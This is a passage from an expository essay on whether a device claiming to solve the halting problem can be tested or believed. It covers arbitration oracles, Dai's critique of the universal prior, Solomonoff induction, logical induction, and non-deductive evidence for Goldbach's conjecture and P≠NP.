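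One way to do this is with a warning light. The light stays on while the tester waits for a program that the device said would halt, and goes out for a moment each time the oldest program on the waiting list stops. If any program halts after the device answered "never halts", the light stays on for good. The light therefore keeps going out if the device is a true oracle, however long the gaps, and eventually stays on forever if the device is faulty. But someone who sees that the light is on can never tell whether it will go out again.

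Kőnig's lemma requires each answer to have only finitely many possible values. If a single observation can be any whole number, some points of the tree have infinitely many branches and the proof fails. Kelly and Schulte show that the conclusion fails too. They construct a complete hypothesis that a program can refute with certainty, although its predictions are so far from computable that no formula of arithmetic defines them. As in Taylor's repair, each observation pairs an answer with a number that makes the answer checkable.

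Taylor and Kosoy therefore did not disagree about the mathematics. Taylor's result holds if a whole number counts as one observation, and fails if each digit counts as one. Kosoy's assumption is right for a physical device, and Taylor accepted the objection.

### The arbitration oracle

Kosoy's theorem allows incomplete hypotheses. Taylor found one that is falsifiable even when every observation is a single bit, and that no ordinary computer can satisfy.

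An arbitration oracle takes any program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or never halts, and always answers 0 or 1. If the program halts, the oracle's answer must match its output. If the program never halts, either answer is acceptable. The hypothesis that a device is an arbitration oracle is falsifiable because the device can only be wrong about programs that halt, and a tester can expose such an error by running the program.

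No program can be an arbitration oracle. Suppose a program A were one. Build a program N that runs A on N's own text and outputs the opposite of A's answer. A always answers, so N halts, and A's answer must therefore match N's output. But N outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction.

Aaronson had set the same task in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calling it the "consistent guessing problem". He used it to give another proof that consistent axioms like those of ZF always leave some statements unsettled. If they settled everything, a program could solve the consistent guessing problem by searching for a proof or disproof of the statement that a given machine outputs 1. A reader pointed out that a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene contains much the same argument.

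People could still use an arbitration oracle to learn something about Goldbach's conjecture. They could ask it about a program that outputs 1 if it finds a counterexample and 0 if it finds a proof in ZF. If ZF is consistent, an answer of 0 from a genuine arbitration oracle means that the conjecture is true, because the oracle would have to answer 1 if there were a counterexample. An answer of 1 means that ZF contains no proof of the conjecture, but the conjecture could still be true. The oracle is guaranteed to answer correctly only when a search would eventually succeed, though that search might take longer than anyone could wait.

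This suggests that arbitration is easier than halting. Aaronson asked whether it is, and Andrew Drucker proved that it is. For any problem that no program can solve, there is an arbitration oracle that would not enable a program to solve it. Taylor gave another proof, for the halting problem, in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. She considers programs that can consult an arbitration oracle. If such a program halts whichever arbitration oracle it consults, a finite proof of this exists, so an ordinary search will find it. A halting oracle can determine whether that search succeeds.

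Some arbitration oracles are not enough to solve the halting problem. If they all were, any program that consults a halting oracle could consult an arbitration oracle instead, so a halting oracle could determine whether programs that consult halting oracles halt. This is impossible, because the diagonal argument applies to those programs just as it does to ordinary ones.

### The ceiling of falsifiability

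Taylor argued that arbitration oracles are the most powerful devices a tester can falsify, because one can use an arbitration oracle to build a convincing imitation of anything stronger. To imitate a halting oracle, we start with the axioms of PA and add axioms saying that the device is a halting oracle. We then go through the statements in the language of these axioms one at a time. For each statement, we write a program that searches for a proof or disproof from the axioms and the statements accepted so far, and outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof. We give this program to the arbitration oracle, and accept the statement if the answer is 1 and its negation if the answer is 0.

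If the starting axioms are consistent, this never leads to a contradiction, because the arbitration oracle has to answer correctly whenever the axioms and earlier choices settle a statement, and either choice is safe otherwise. The procedure eventually reaches every question a tester could ask, and PA never refutes any of the answers.

A reader doubted that consistency with PA was the right standard, since a tester might have good reason to adopt stronger axioms. A theorem Dana Scott proved in 1962 removes most of this worry. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) presents the theorem in terms of completions of PA, which are consistent sets of statements that extend PA and settle every question in its language. Taylor's procedure produces one. Scott showed that any completion of PA can be used to compute a sequence that passes a given mechanical test forever, if such a sequence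 exists. So if a true halting oracle would always pass some test, a device built from an arbitration oracle can pass it too, whatever axioms the testers used to design it.

According to Taylor, giving the tester an arbitration oracle too does not let it refute any more than it could without one. Another reader asked whether this was still true if the tester's oracle was independent of the one inside the imitation, and the discussion ended without a proof. But it follows from the argument in Taylor's comparison with the halting problem, provided that the test has to work with every arbitration oracle. If the test would reject a device whichever arbitration oracle the tester used, an ordinary search can discover this, so the search is itself a test that needs no oracle.

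### Surviving tests is not confirmation

A device that is falsifiable and has never failed may still be a fake. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis points out that every finite list of numbers is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences as well as uncomputable ones, so nobody could tell from a device's output that it was printing an uncomputable one. The same is true of an arbitration oracle, because some ordinary program would have passed every test so far.

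This problem also applies to ordinary computers. Kelly and Schulte prove that no method, computable or not, can verify a complete hypothesis with certainty if every observation could have turned out differently. They credit the argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. But a tester can adopt a rule under which credence that a device carries out a particular computation tends to 1 if it does and to 0 if it does not. By Kosoy's theorem, no program can follow such a rule for a halting oracle.

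In another discussion, someone suggested to Kosoy that belief could still be justified. They argued that if the cleverest scientists could not devise a test that the device failed, it would start to look unreasonable to insist that proof of fraud was still to come. They also saw a problem with using the non-standard device to defend scepticism about hypercomputers, since that device is itself a hypercomputer.

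This second point is correct. Given any program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or never halts, one can ask the non-standard device about a modified version that halts only if the original outputs 1. If the original outputs 1, the device answers "halts". If the original outputs 0, PA proves that the modified version runs forever, so the device answers "never halts". The device therefore does what an arbitration oracle must do, which no program can. Kosoy had already granted that in the limit a tester could become certain of having a hypercomputer without knowing which kind. Someone who doubts that hypercomputers exist has a better alternative hypothesis, that the device is an ordinary computer that answers "never halts" about any program that runs past a time limit, as long as nobody has found a program for which that answer is wrong.

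A reader suggested to Taylor that people might accept the hypothesis "this is a halting oracle", even though they cannot falsify it, because it is very simple and explains the data. Simplicity is among the criteria that Chow ranked as silver, below experimental testing.

Taylor agreed that a true halting oracle is probably a more likely explanation than an arbitration oracle set up to imitate one, because the imitation takes longer to describe. She wanted to keep this shift in credence separate from falsification, though she noted that in practice falsification also rests on untestable assumptions, such as that the tester's memory is reliable. Simplicity also gives only a constant-factor advantage. If the imitation starts out a thousand times less likely, it will still be about a thousand times less likely after a million successful tests, because it would have passed them too.

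## Whether evidence can overcome a prior that excludes uncomputable physics

When tests cannot distinguish a true oracle from an imitation, much depends on the prior, the set of credences someone holds before seeing the evidence. In 2005, Wei Dai argued that the best-known general recipe for choosing a prior gives a halting oracle zero probability, and that no evidence could change this.

### Bayes' rule and the universal prior

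Under Bayes' rule, we should update on evidence by multiplying our credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair, with credence 0.99, or two-headed, with credence 0.01, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability of this is 1/1,024 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin. The products are about 0.00097 and 0.01, so after rescaling, the credence that the coin is two-headed rises to about 0.91.

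If two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, observing it does not change the ratio of their probabilities. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 0 stays at 0, because 0 times anything is 0.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose the starting credences that Bayes' rule updates. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Each hypothesis is a program that computes probabilities for future observations. Its starting weight is 2^(-K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same probabilities, so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights form the universal prior, and updating it by Bayes' rule is called Solomonoff induction. The prior favours data that short programs can produce. A few lines of code can print a million 1s, but a typical record of a million coin flips needs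 a program about as long as the record. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so its supporters treat it as an ideal to approximate.

### Dai's argument

In the story that Dai (2005) told in *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens announce that some laws of physics are not computable. They offer sealed boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People are ready to buy, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale, because it reasons with the universal prior. The argument has four steps:

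1. The universal prior gives positive weight only to hypotheses that a program can compute. No program can compute all the answers of a halting oracle, so the hypothesis that the box is one has probability zero.
2. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.
3. People who had seen the box pass enough tests would come to believe that it was a halting oracle.
4. The universal prior therefore fails to capture what people mean by learning from experience.

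The first two steps are mathematical. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that uncomputable environments have weight zero, and note that adding them to the theory would not change any prediction. They see little harm in the exclusion because every physical system they know of is computable.

Finney disputed the third step. He distinguished what people would believe from what they should believe, and concluded that anyone who accepts the universal prior should say that the aliens are cheating. He compared a universe with real halting oracles to a formula that is obviously both true and false. That comparison goes too far, because a halting oracle is contradictory only if it is a program, and a device need not be one.

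Basing the prior on stronger machines, such as Turing machines that can consult a halting oracle, gives that oracle positive weight. But the diagonal argument applies to the stronger machines too, so none of them can determine which machines of their own kind halt, and a device that could would have probability zero. Dai once proposed avoiding this hierarchy of machines by weighting each object according to its shortest description in the language of set theory. But Alfred Tarski's theorem implies that set theory cannot define truth for its own statements, so a device that correctly judged every statement of set theory would have no description and therefore no weight.

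Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gave a version that applies to any probability distribution P. Let ε be an extremely small number that is quick to write down. The phrase "the first object in alphabetical order to which P gives a probability below ε" is a short description of an object, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give that object a much larger probability than P does, whatever P is.

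Anyone can fill a particular gap by hand, for example by giving the halting oracle a credence of 10^(-12) and scaling everything else down slightly. Dai's extension shows that every formal prior still leaves some gap. This makes the fourth step less damaging to the universal prior, because any formal rival would have the same kind of defect. Finney took the extension as a reason to stay with computable hypotheses, since he saw no principled place to stop after leaving them. Dai left open whether induction has no formal description, nobody has found the right one yet, or human intuition is wrong.

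### Three explanations of a perfect score

The AI in Dai's story attributes the box's success to pure chance, but the universal prior does not imply this. In a reply that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel forwarded to the list, Moshe Looks pointed out that a machine could solve the halting problem for all programs up to some enormous size. The prior gives such a machine a positive probability, and Looks said it would be his best guess about what the box is.

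Some made-up credences can illustrate how tests affect the rival explanations. Suppose someone assigns a credence of 10^(-12) to the box being a true oracle and 10^(-6) to its being a finite impostor, which answers every question the testers can check correctly but gets some of the others wrong. The remaining credence goes to the box being a guesser, which picks yes or no at random with equal probability. The testers ask yes-or-no questions to which they know the answers, and the box gets them all right.

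| | Before testing | After 20 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True oracle | 10^(-12) | 5 × 10^(-7) | 10^(-6) |
| Finite impostor | 10^(-6) | 0.51 | 0.999999 |
| Guesser | 0.999999 | 0.49 | 8 × 10^(-25) |

The guesser has a 1 in 2^100 chance of passing 100 tests, so passing them almost eliminates that hypothesis. This is the only reason the credence in a true oracle has grown a millionfold. The impostor is still a million times more likely than the oracle, because both were certain to pass. If the oracle's prior had been zero, its credence would have stayed at zero, and the other two rows would look the same.

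Tests of this kind therefore only weakly support Dai's third step. Goertzel went further and argued that no evidence a finite mind could understand would distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so such a mind should give the two the same probability.

Dai replied to Looks with a version of the argument that does not require belief in a true oracle. The universal prior gives a probability of about 2^(-S) to a box that is right about every program of up to S bits. This shrinks towards zero as S grows, whereas a person's credence would level off at some positive value. Even if tests somehow established that the box is right about every program of up to S bits, the prior would give a probability of only about 2^(-100) to its being right up to S + 100 bits, however large S is, while most people would think this much more likely.

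The figure of 2^(-S) comes from Omega, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a program halts if coin flips determine its bits. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another. The first S binary digits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to S bits halt. To find out, one can run all programs in parallel and, each time one halts, add 2^(-L) to a running total, where L is its length. Once the total reaches the number given by those S digits, any program of up to S bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above Omega. Chaitin proved that no program much shorter than S bits can print these digits, so no program that short can determine which of the programs halt.

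### Whether a cheat is always likelier

Finney thought that a cheat would always be the better explanation, because the aliens' tricks might need extremely large numbers but not infinite ones. He argued that anyone who doubts the aliens could handle such large numbers should be infinitely more doubtful that they could handle infinity.

In a later online discussion, someone imagined a home experiment with liquid nitrogen, a laser and a kumquat that appeared to solve the halting problem. Another participant said he would never conclude that it did, because he found it about as plausible that he was living in a simulation whose operators were tricking him. The first asked how many times the second would repeat a cycle in which he proposes a program that would explain the results, finds a question that the program would get wrong, and has to propose another program when the experiment answers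 the question correctly.

The diagonal argument guarantees that each proposed program gets some question wrong. That question is about a machine that does the opposite of what the program predicts, so the testers can find the right answer by running the program on it. This works only if they can run the program to the end, so repeating the test never excludes an impostor with far more computing power than they have, such as simulators with a powerful but ordinary computer. Simulators who could answer every halting question would need a halting oracle themselves, so attributing the answers to them means accepting that uncomputable physics exists outside the simulation.

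Someone raised a similar objection to Dai, doubting that any amount of testing could convince him because cheating never seemed harder than building a real oracle. Dai replied that if physics allows halting oracles, at some point building one must become easier than building the next cheat. Ruling out cheats one by one should therefore raise our credence that a halting oracle is possible, but under the universal prior it cannot. The objector agreed and suggested looking at the size of the device, since there seem to be limits on how small the parts of a computer can be.

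The earlier figures illustrate Dai's point. Suppose the impostor's credence of 10^(-6) is divided among an infinite list of cheats, with half going to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. After the testers have ruled out the guesser and the first 20 cheats, the oracle's credence is 0.51, slightly more than that of all the remaining cheats together. After they have ruled out 30 cheats, it is 0.999. However the impostor's credence is divided, the oracle's credence eventually approaches 1, because the combined share of the remaining cheats must shrink towards zero. But if the oracle starts with zero credence, ruling out a cheat only raises the credence of the remaining cheats.

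Dai's reply is right in principle, but testers would probably run out of cheats they could exclude long before the oracle became more probable than the remaining ones. One cheat is a computer with a time limit of 10^100 steps. Another has the hundredth Ackermann number as its limit, which takes only a little longer to describe. A prior that favours short descriptions gives both substantial probability, and nobody could run a program for long enough to catch the second. Excluding cheats should therefore raise the credence in an oracle somewhat, unless its prior is zero, but it need not make the oracle more likely than not.

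### Predicting a device that the prior excludes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, granted that the universal prior gives no weight to uncomputable hypotheses but denied that this was a fault. In a 2009 reply to Dai, he said that the prior is meant to do as well as any computable method of assigning probabilities, including that of a person who believes in oracles, and does not assume that the universe is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes the same two defenses of the prior. One assumes that nature is computable, which he finds hard to evaluate, while the other assumes only that people's methods of prediction are computable, which he finds plausible.

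A theorem supports Yudkowsky's reply. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, so one who said 1/2 loses one bit and one who was certain and right loses nothing. The universal prior is a weighted mixture of all computable forecasters, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that a forecaster with weight w gives it. Over the whole sequence, the mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that forecaster. If w is 2^(-50), the gap never exceeds 50 bits, however long the sequence is and even if no program could produce it.

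The prior also predicts a halting oracle's answers surprisingly well in absolute terms. The reason is a lemma that Barzdiņš (1968) proved in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong* to a set whose members a program can list. The programs that halt form such a set. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, call the relevant part easy to prove. Take the first n programs in some fixed order. To recover which of them halt, one needs to know only how many do:

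1. Let k be the number of these programs that halt. Since k is between 0 and n, it takes about log n bits to write down.
2. Run all n programs side by side until k of them have stopped.
3. The others will never halt.

For a million programs, k takes 20 bits, so a program that is told n needs only those 20 bits and a fixed set of instructions to produce a million answers. A program that also has to store n may need about 2 log n bits. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, proved that the 2 log n bound is the best possible for sets of this kind in general. The universal prior includes a finite program that has the right k built in and gets all million answers right. Because this program is short, it has enough weight to keep the prior's total loss to a few dozen bits plus a constant, whereas guessing by coin toss would lose a million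 bits. So although the prior rules out an oracle, it soon predicts nearly all of the oracle's answers with confidence.

This also makes Dai's 2^(-100) less strange. There are roughly 2^100 times as many programs of up to S + 100 bits as of up to S bits. A probability of 2^(-100) that the box is right about all of them corresponds to a total loss of 100 bits, spread over an astronomical number of questions. On average, the prior gives the next answer a probability very close to 1 of being right.

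However, the second part of the lemma makes this less reassuring for real reasoners. For some lists of programs, the compressed answers take up at least a fixed fraction of n bits if decompression must finish within a computable time limit. The short description works only for someone who can wait as long as the kth program takes to stop. On such a list, every computable forecaster keeps losing a fixed fraction of a bit per question on average. This would include both a person and a real AI that approximated the universal prior.

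### Digits that cannot be compressed

A device that printed the digits of Omega would be much harder to predict than one that printed halting answers. The first million halting answers contain only about as much information as the first 20 digits of Omega, so most of them are redundant, while Omega's digits have no redundancy. As a participant in *does solomonoff always win* noted, the universal prior treats Omega's digits as a random string, and its probability that the next digit is 1 settles at one half. The prior therefore loses about a thousand bits on the first thousand digits. Someone convinced that the device prints Omega can't do much better, because they can't compute the digits either.

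Suppose two sealed devices both print Omega, the second always a moment behind the first. The universal prior cannot predict the first device, but it soon predicts the second almost perfectly, because "the second device repeats the first" is a short program. If that rule takes 30 bits to state, the prior's total log loss on the second device is about 30 bits.

The same point answers an objection from another online discussion. Suppose aliens sell us a sheet of paper that they say lists the first thousand digits of Omega, and over several generations we verify a few of them. According to the objector, the universal prior would give the next digit only a 50% chance of being correct, however many had already checked out, whereas a person would become more confident. The 50% figure is right for guessing a digit that nobody has seen. But once the sheet is among the data, "each digit we verify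 will match the sheet" is a computable rule, and its credence rises with every match, much as a person's would.

### The next answer and the nature of the device

Predicting each answer well does not guarantee a correct belief about all of them together. Even when the device is a true oracle, the universal prior can assign a probability close to one that the next answer will be right, while assigning probability zero to the device always being right.

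Dai gave an example in which a person's long-term prediction is better than the universal prior's. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. A sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. The first five runs of ones have lengths 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the lengths eventually outgrow every computable function. During the long runs, the probability that the universal prior assigns to another zero ever appearing falls arbitrarily close to 0. A mathematician who suspects what the sequence is would correctly keep that probability well above 0.

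Such beliefs can also affect decisions. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that after a long run of ones, the universal prior gives a zero a higher probability if the length of the run is a simple number. A zero is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. Dai described a betting game on a similar sequence, in which a bet on "one" always pays a minute fixed sum and a bet on "zero" pays much more, but only if a zero comes. A person who knows that the gaps between zeros grow faster than any program can compute always bets on "one". Someone who bets according to the universal prior keeps trying "zero" at simple numbers and, Dai argued, falls behind without limit, though more and more slowly.

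The difference matters most to someone who wants to learn mathematics from the device. The universal prior may assign a very high probability to the device printing "never halts" when given the Goldbach program. This prediction concerns only the device's output, and it would be correct even if the device had merely run the program for a finite time and printed "never halts" when it reached its time limit.

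## Evidence for a conjecture that nobody has proved

Mathematicians form strong beliefs about statements that nobody has proved. Most are nearly certain that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and most computer scientists are confident that P and NP differ. Their evidence comes from calculations, partial results, and how well a conjecture fits with the rest of mathematics.

### Credences about fixed facts

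Bayes' rule cannot describe how calculations support a conjecture, because standard probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of every theorem, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The statement that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes is a theorem, so a reasoner who follows the theory already gives it a credence of 1. Confirming it therefore cannot change their credence in anything, including Goldbach's conjecture.

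People have sensible intermediate credences about fixed mathematical facts. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added the number they form to 1,000,000 and asked whether the result was prime. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so he gave it a 7% chance. The number turned out to be 1,006,441, which is prime. The 7% was still reasonable before he checked, because most of the many similar ways he could have picked the digits would have given a number that isn't prime. Goldbach's conjecture doesn't obviously belong to such a family, so it is harder to say what a credence in it should be based on.

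In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, including Jessica Taylor, published *Logical Induction*, a theory of how credences about mathematics should change as a reasoner does more calculation. They imagine a market:

1. Traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price works as a credence.
2. Each day, a program that searches for proofs announces more theorems.
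3. Each trader is a program that has only polynomial time to choose its trades.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. The theorems announced so far determine which losses and gains are still possible.

If no trader can exploit the market, its prices form a logical inductor. Garrabrant and his co-authors showed that a program can compute such prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

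A logical inductor learns patterns before it can check the individual cases. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then 10^(10^n) is the sum of two primes for every positive integer n. These numbers soon become too long to write out, let alone test. But the price on day n of the statement about 10^(10^n) still tends to 1, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market by buying shares in these statements whenever they were cheap. The price of the conjecture itself tends to 1 if the axioms prove it and to 0 if it is false. If it is true but the axioms can't prove it, the price settles somewhere below 1, no matter how many cases are confirmed.

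All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the prices on the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor. So the theory shows that a reasoner can have orderly credences without logical omniscience, but it gives almost no guidance about what credence to give Goldbach's conjecture today. That depends on the evidence for the conjecture itself.

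### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

Leonhard Euler had checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 1,000 by 1742, and computers had reached 4 × 10^18 by 2014, according to the encyclopedia article *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*. Inferring a general claim from instances like these is called enumerative induction.

Gowers uses Bayes' rule, applied loosely, to show how much a confirmed instance should count. Suppose that a conjecture A implies a statement B, and that B turns out to be true. Then

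credence in A afterwards = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B if A is false) × P(A is false)).

Suppose A implies B, and the credence in A is 0.5. Learning that B is true raises that credence to 0.99 if B had only a 1% chance of being true if A were false, but only to 0.51 if B had a 95% chance. A single case of Goldbach's conjecture is even weaker evidence, because primes are so common that 10,000,000 would almost certainly be the sum of two of them even if the conjecture failed for some other number.

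Counting the ways to write each number as a sum of two primes gives much better evidence. In 1894 Georg Cantor published a table of these counts for even numbers up to 1,000, which showed that they tend to grow. Around 100,000, every even number has at least 500. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, gives a rough argument for why this happens:

1. By the prime number theorem, there are about N/ln N primes up to N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
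2. These primes form about ½(N/ln N)² pairs.
3. Almost all the pairs add up to an even number no larger than 2N, and there are only N such numbers.
4. A typical one is therefore the sum of about ½N/(ln N)² pairs.

When 2N is 4 × 10^18, this comes to about 560 trillion pairs. The true figure is higher, because the argument leaves out pairs in which one prime is larger than N.

Gowers describes a more accurate version, in which the primes behave like numbers drawn at random from those that are not multiples of small primes. This model predicts that an even multiple of 3 should have about twice as many pairs as other even numbers of similar size. Even small numbers show the effect. 90 has nine pairs and 96 has seven, whereas 92, 94 and 98 have four, five and three. For large numbers, the model's predictions match the tables almost exactly. Gowers finds this much more persuasive than the mere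 absence of a counterexample, because the predictions are precise and could easily have been wrong. The same model correctly predicts the number of twin prime pairs in the ranges that people have examined.

If the model is right, a large counterexample is almost impossible. A number expected to have 560 trillion pairs would have less than a 1 in 10^(10^14) chance of having none, and the total chance of a failure at any larger number would also be below that figure. Because these figures assume the model is right, they can't serve as a credence that the conjecture is false. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the primes keep behaving like random draws at sizes that nobody can examine.

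Mathematicians have also proved several statements weaker than Goldbach's conjecture. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. Others have proved that every even number is the sum of at most six primes, and that any exceptions to the conjecture make up a share of the even numbers up to N that approaches zero as N grows. Paseau argues that results like these make the conjecture more credible, especially when they are varied and close to it.

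### Whether small numbers are a fair sample

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker objected that the confirmed cases are a biased sample. Any number people can test is tiny compared with almost all others, and size affects a number's properties. He concluded that mathematicians should not, and mostly do not, give weight to enumerative induction by itself. Gottlob Frege had made a similar point in the nineteenth century, arguing that position in the number series matters in a way that position in space does not.

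Three claims about primes show that the danger is real. George Pólya proposed in 1919 that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Franz Mertens's conjecture, from 1897, concerns a running total over the whole numbers, starting at 1. The total rises by 1 for each product of an even number of different primes, falls by 1 for each product of an odd number, and stays the same for any number with a repeated prime factor. Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1, the total after n numbers lies between −√n and √n. The third claim is that the logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to x, always gives slightly too many.

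| Claim | Holds at least up to | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's | 906,150,256 | Refuted in 1958; first fails at 906,150,257 |
| Mertens's | 10^16 | Refuted in 1985; fails somewhere below 10^(7 × 10^39) |
| The formula always gives too many primes | 10^19 | Refuted by J. E. Littlewood in 1914; fails near 1.4 × 10^316 |

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that Mertens's conjecture fails for some number, but nobody has found one. Littlewood likewise proved that the error in the logarithmic integral's estimate of the number of primes changes sign infinitely often, although it had the same sign at every value then known.

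These examples count against trusting a run of successes, but much less against believing Goldbach's conjecture. Pólya's and Mertens's claims are both about running totals that rise and fall by 1. If coin tosses determined the steps, each total would be certain to cross its limit eventually. The same reasoning predicts that the number of primes will sometimes exceed the formula's estimate. In all three cases, the numerical record supported the claim but a random model counted against it, whereas both support Goldbach's conjecture.

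Paseau similarly replies to Baker that, since the number of pairs grows, the smallest even numbers are the most likely to fail, so the sample is biased *against* the conjecture. Baker accepts this for Goldbach's conjecture, and in 2024 he argued that small numbers are harder tests in general, because they are more likely to be boundary cases and to combine several special properties. One exception concerns perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have long conjectured that every perfect number is even, and have proved that an odd one would have to be larger than 10^1500. Paseau regards the small cases of this conjecture as easy tests, so checking them gives it little support.

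He also has an argument that applies to every conjecture about the whole numbers. If each further confirmed case adds at least a little support, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the total keeps rising but can never pass 1, so it must approach some limit. Nearly all the support that instances can ever provide therefore comes from an initial stretch of cases. This answers a sceptic who thinks that larger cases would be worth much more. But the argument doesn't show where the initial stretch ends, and the limit might be low, so a critic could accept every step and still hold that no number of instances would raise the support above 0.1.

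Evidence supports a conjecture if it would have looked different had the conjecture been false. In a discussion of conjectures that later failed, one reader called the first ten trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function only mild evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, which is a claim about where those zeros lie. If the hypothesis were false, the reader suggested, exceptions might appear only once log log t was large, where t measures how far up a zero lies. At t = 3 × 10^12, roughly where systematic checks had reached, log log t is about 3.4, and it reaches 10 only when t is about 10^9,566. The reader found the spacing between zeros much more convincing because it closely matched a detailed prediction.

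### Knowledge without proof

Paseau goes further and claims that people can *know* a mathematical statement that nobody has proved. In *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, he calls this view Revisionism. He calls the usual view, that such knowledge requires somebody to have a proof, Traditionalism. He sets aside knowledge that people get from others, since almost everyone who knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true learned it that way. He argues that the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is stronger than the evidence for many scientific claims that we readily say we know.

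In one of his arguments, Paseau surveys the main philosophical accounts of knowledge and finds no popular account that lets in proofs and keeps out all other mathematical evidence. For example, some philosophers hold that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process, and evidence short of proof can meet that condition. Others require a causal connection between the fact and the belief, which cannot apply to numbers because numbers don't cause anything. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because philosophers designed most of these accounts with perception and everyday facts in mind, and a traditionalist could add a condition for mathematics.

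His argument from axioms is more convincing. Every proof starts from axioms, and some axioms of set theory are not obvious. Mathematicians accept them partly because they lead to the results people want and have never led to a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof would have to come from a stronger system, whose consistency would then be in question. So anyone who claims to know that ZF is consistent, and hence that the 215-state machine never halts, must at some point rely on something other than proof.

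Paul Blain Levy, in *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2022), holds that inductive evidence never suffices for mathematical belief. On his account, such belief comes from intuitions about what mathematics describes, and one must accept or doubt each intuition as a whole. Someone who doubts the intuition behind a theory therefore can't justify believing that the theory is consistent by pointing out that nobody has found a contradiction in it. He concludes that people who doubt the axiom of choice should also doubt the consistency of third-order arithmetic, a fairly modest theory.

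Levy's view gives a clear reason not to treat a conjecture as settled after a long run of successes, and the failures of Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures support this. His view accounts for confidence less convincingly. If inductive evidence gave a conjecture no support, we would have no reason to be more confident in Goldbach's conjecture than in its negation, and mathematicians would have no guide to which statements are worth trying to prove. Someone could accept much of Levy's position by reserving the word "belief" for full acceptance, while still having a very high credence in Goldbach's conjecture.

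Another defence of Traditionalism compares the conjecture to a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket in a million has excellent evidence that it will lose, but we wouldn't normally say they know it will. If the ticket won, nothing would explain why that one did. In contrast, if a law of physics failed after passing every test, physicists would expect to find out why, and if a published proof reached a false conclusion, it would contain a faulty step. A traditionalist can argue that we know something only if we would expect to find an explanation if it turned out to be false, and that Goldbach's conjecture might fail at some enormous number for no reason.

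Paseau replies that a ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses, which is not true of the best mathematical evidence. The random model supports a further answer here, because a failure among numbers that should have hundreds of trillions of pairs would be so unlikely to happen by chance that mathematicians would look for an unknown structure in the primes to explain it.

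Part of the dispute is about the word "known". Mathematicians use it to mean "proved", and Paseau thinks they are mistaken, since they are experts on mathematics rather than on knowledge. A referee suggested to him that in mathematical contexts the word may just mean "known on the basis of proof". If so, both sides can be right, and it is more useful to ask how much confidence the evidence supports.

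### Reasons to believe that P and NP differ

People similarly asked Scott Aaronson why, without a proof, computer scientists' consensus that P and NP differ was more than a shared prejudice. In *Reasons to believe* (2006), he gave ten arguments that they differ. When a reader objected that he was stating an unproved claim as fact, he answered that he distinguished between "what I can prove and what I merely know is true".

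Some of the ten arguments rely on failed attempts to find fast algorithms. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. 3-SAT, the problem about switch settings, is NP-complete, and so are thousands of other problems. After half a century of work, nobody had found a fast algorithm for any of them, even though the computer industry badly wanted one.

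Nobody had proved that P and NP differ, either, but Aaronson answered that this was less surprising than the failure to find an algorithm. If the classes were equal, it would be hard to explain why nobody had found an algorithm, whereas computer scientists understand in detail why a proof that the classes differ would be hard to find. Suppose someone starts at 50:50 and thinks that in fifty years researchers would fail to find an algorithm with probability 0.2 if one exists, and would fail to find a proof with probability 0.9 if the classes differ. If fifty years pass with neither, their credence that the classes differ should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

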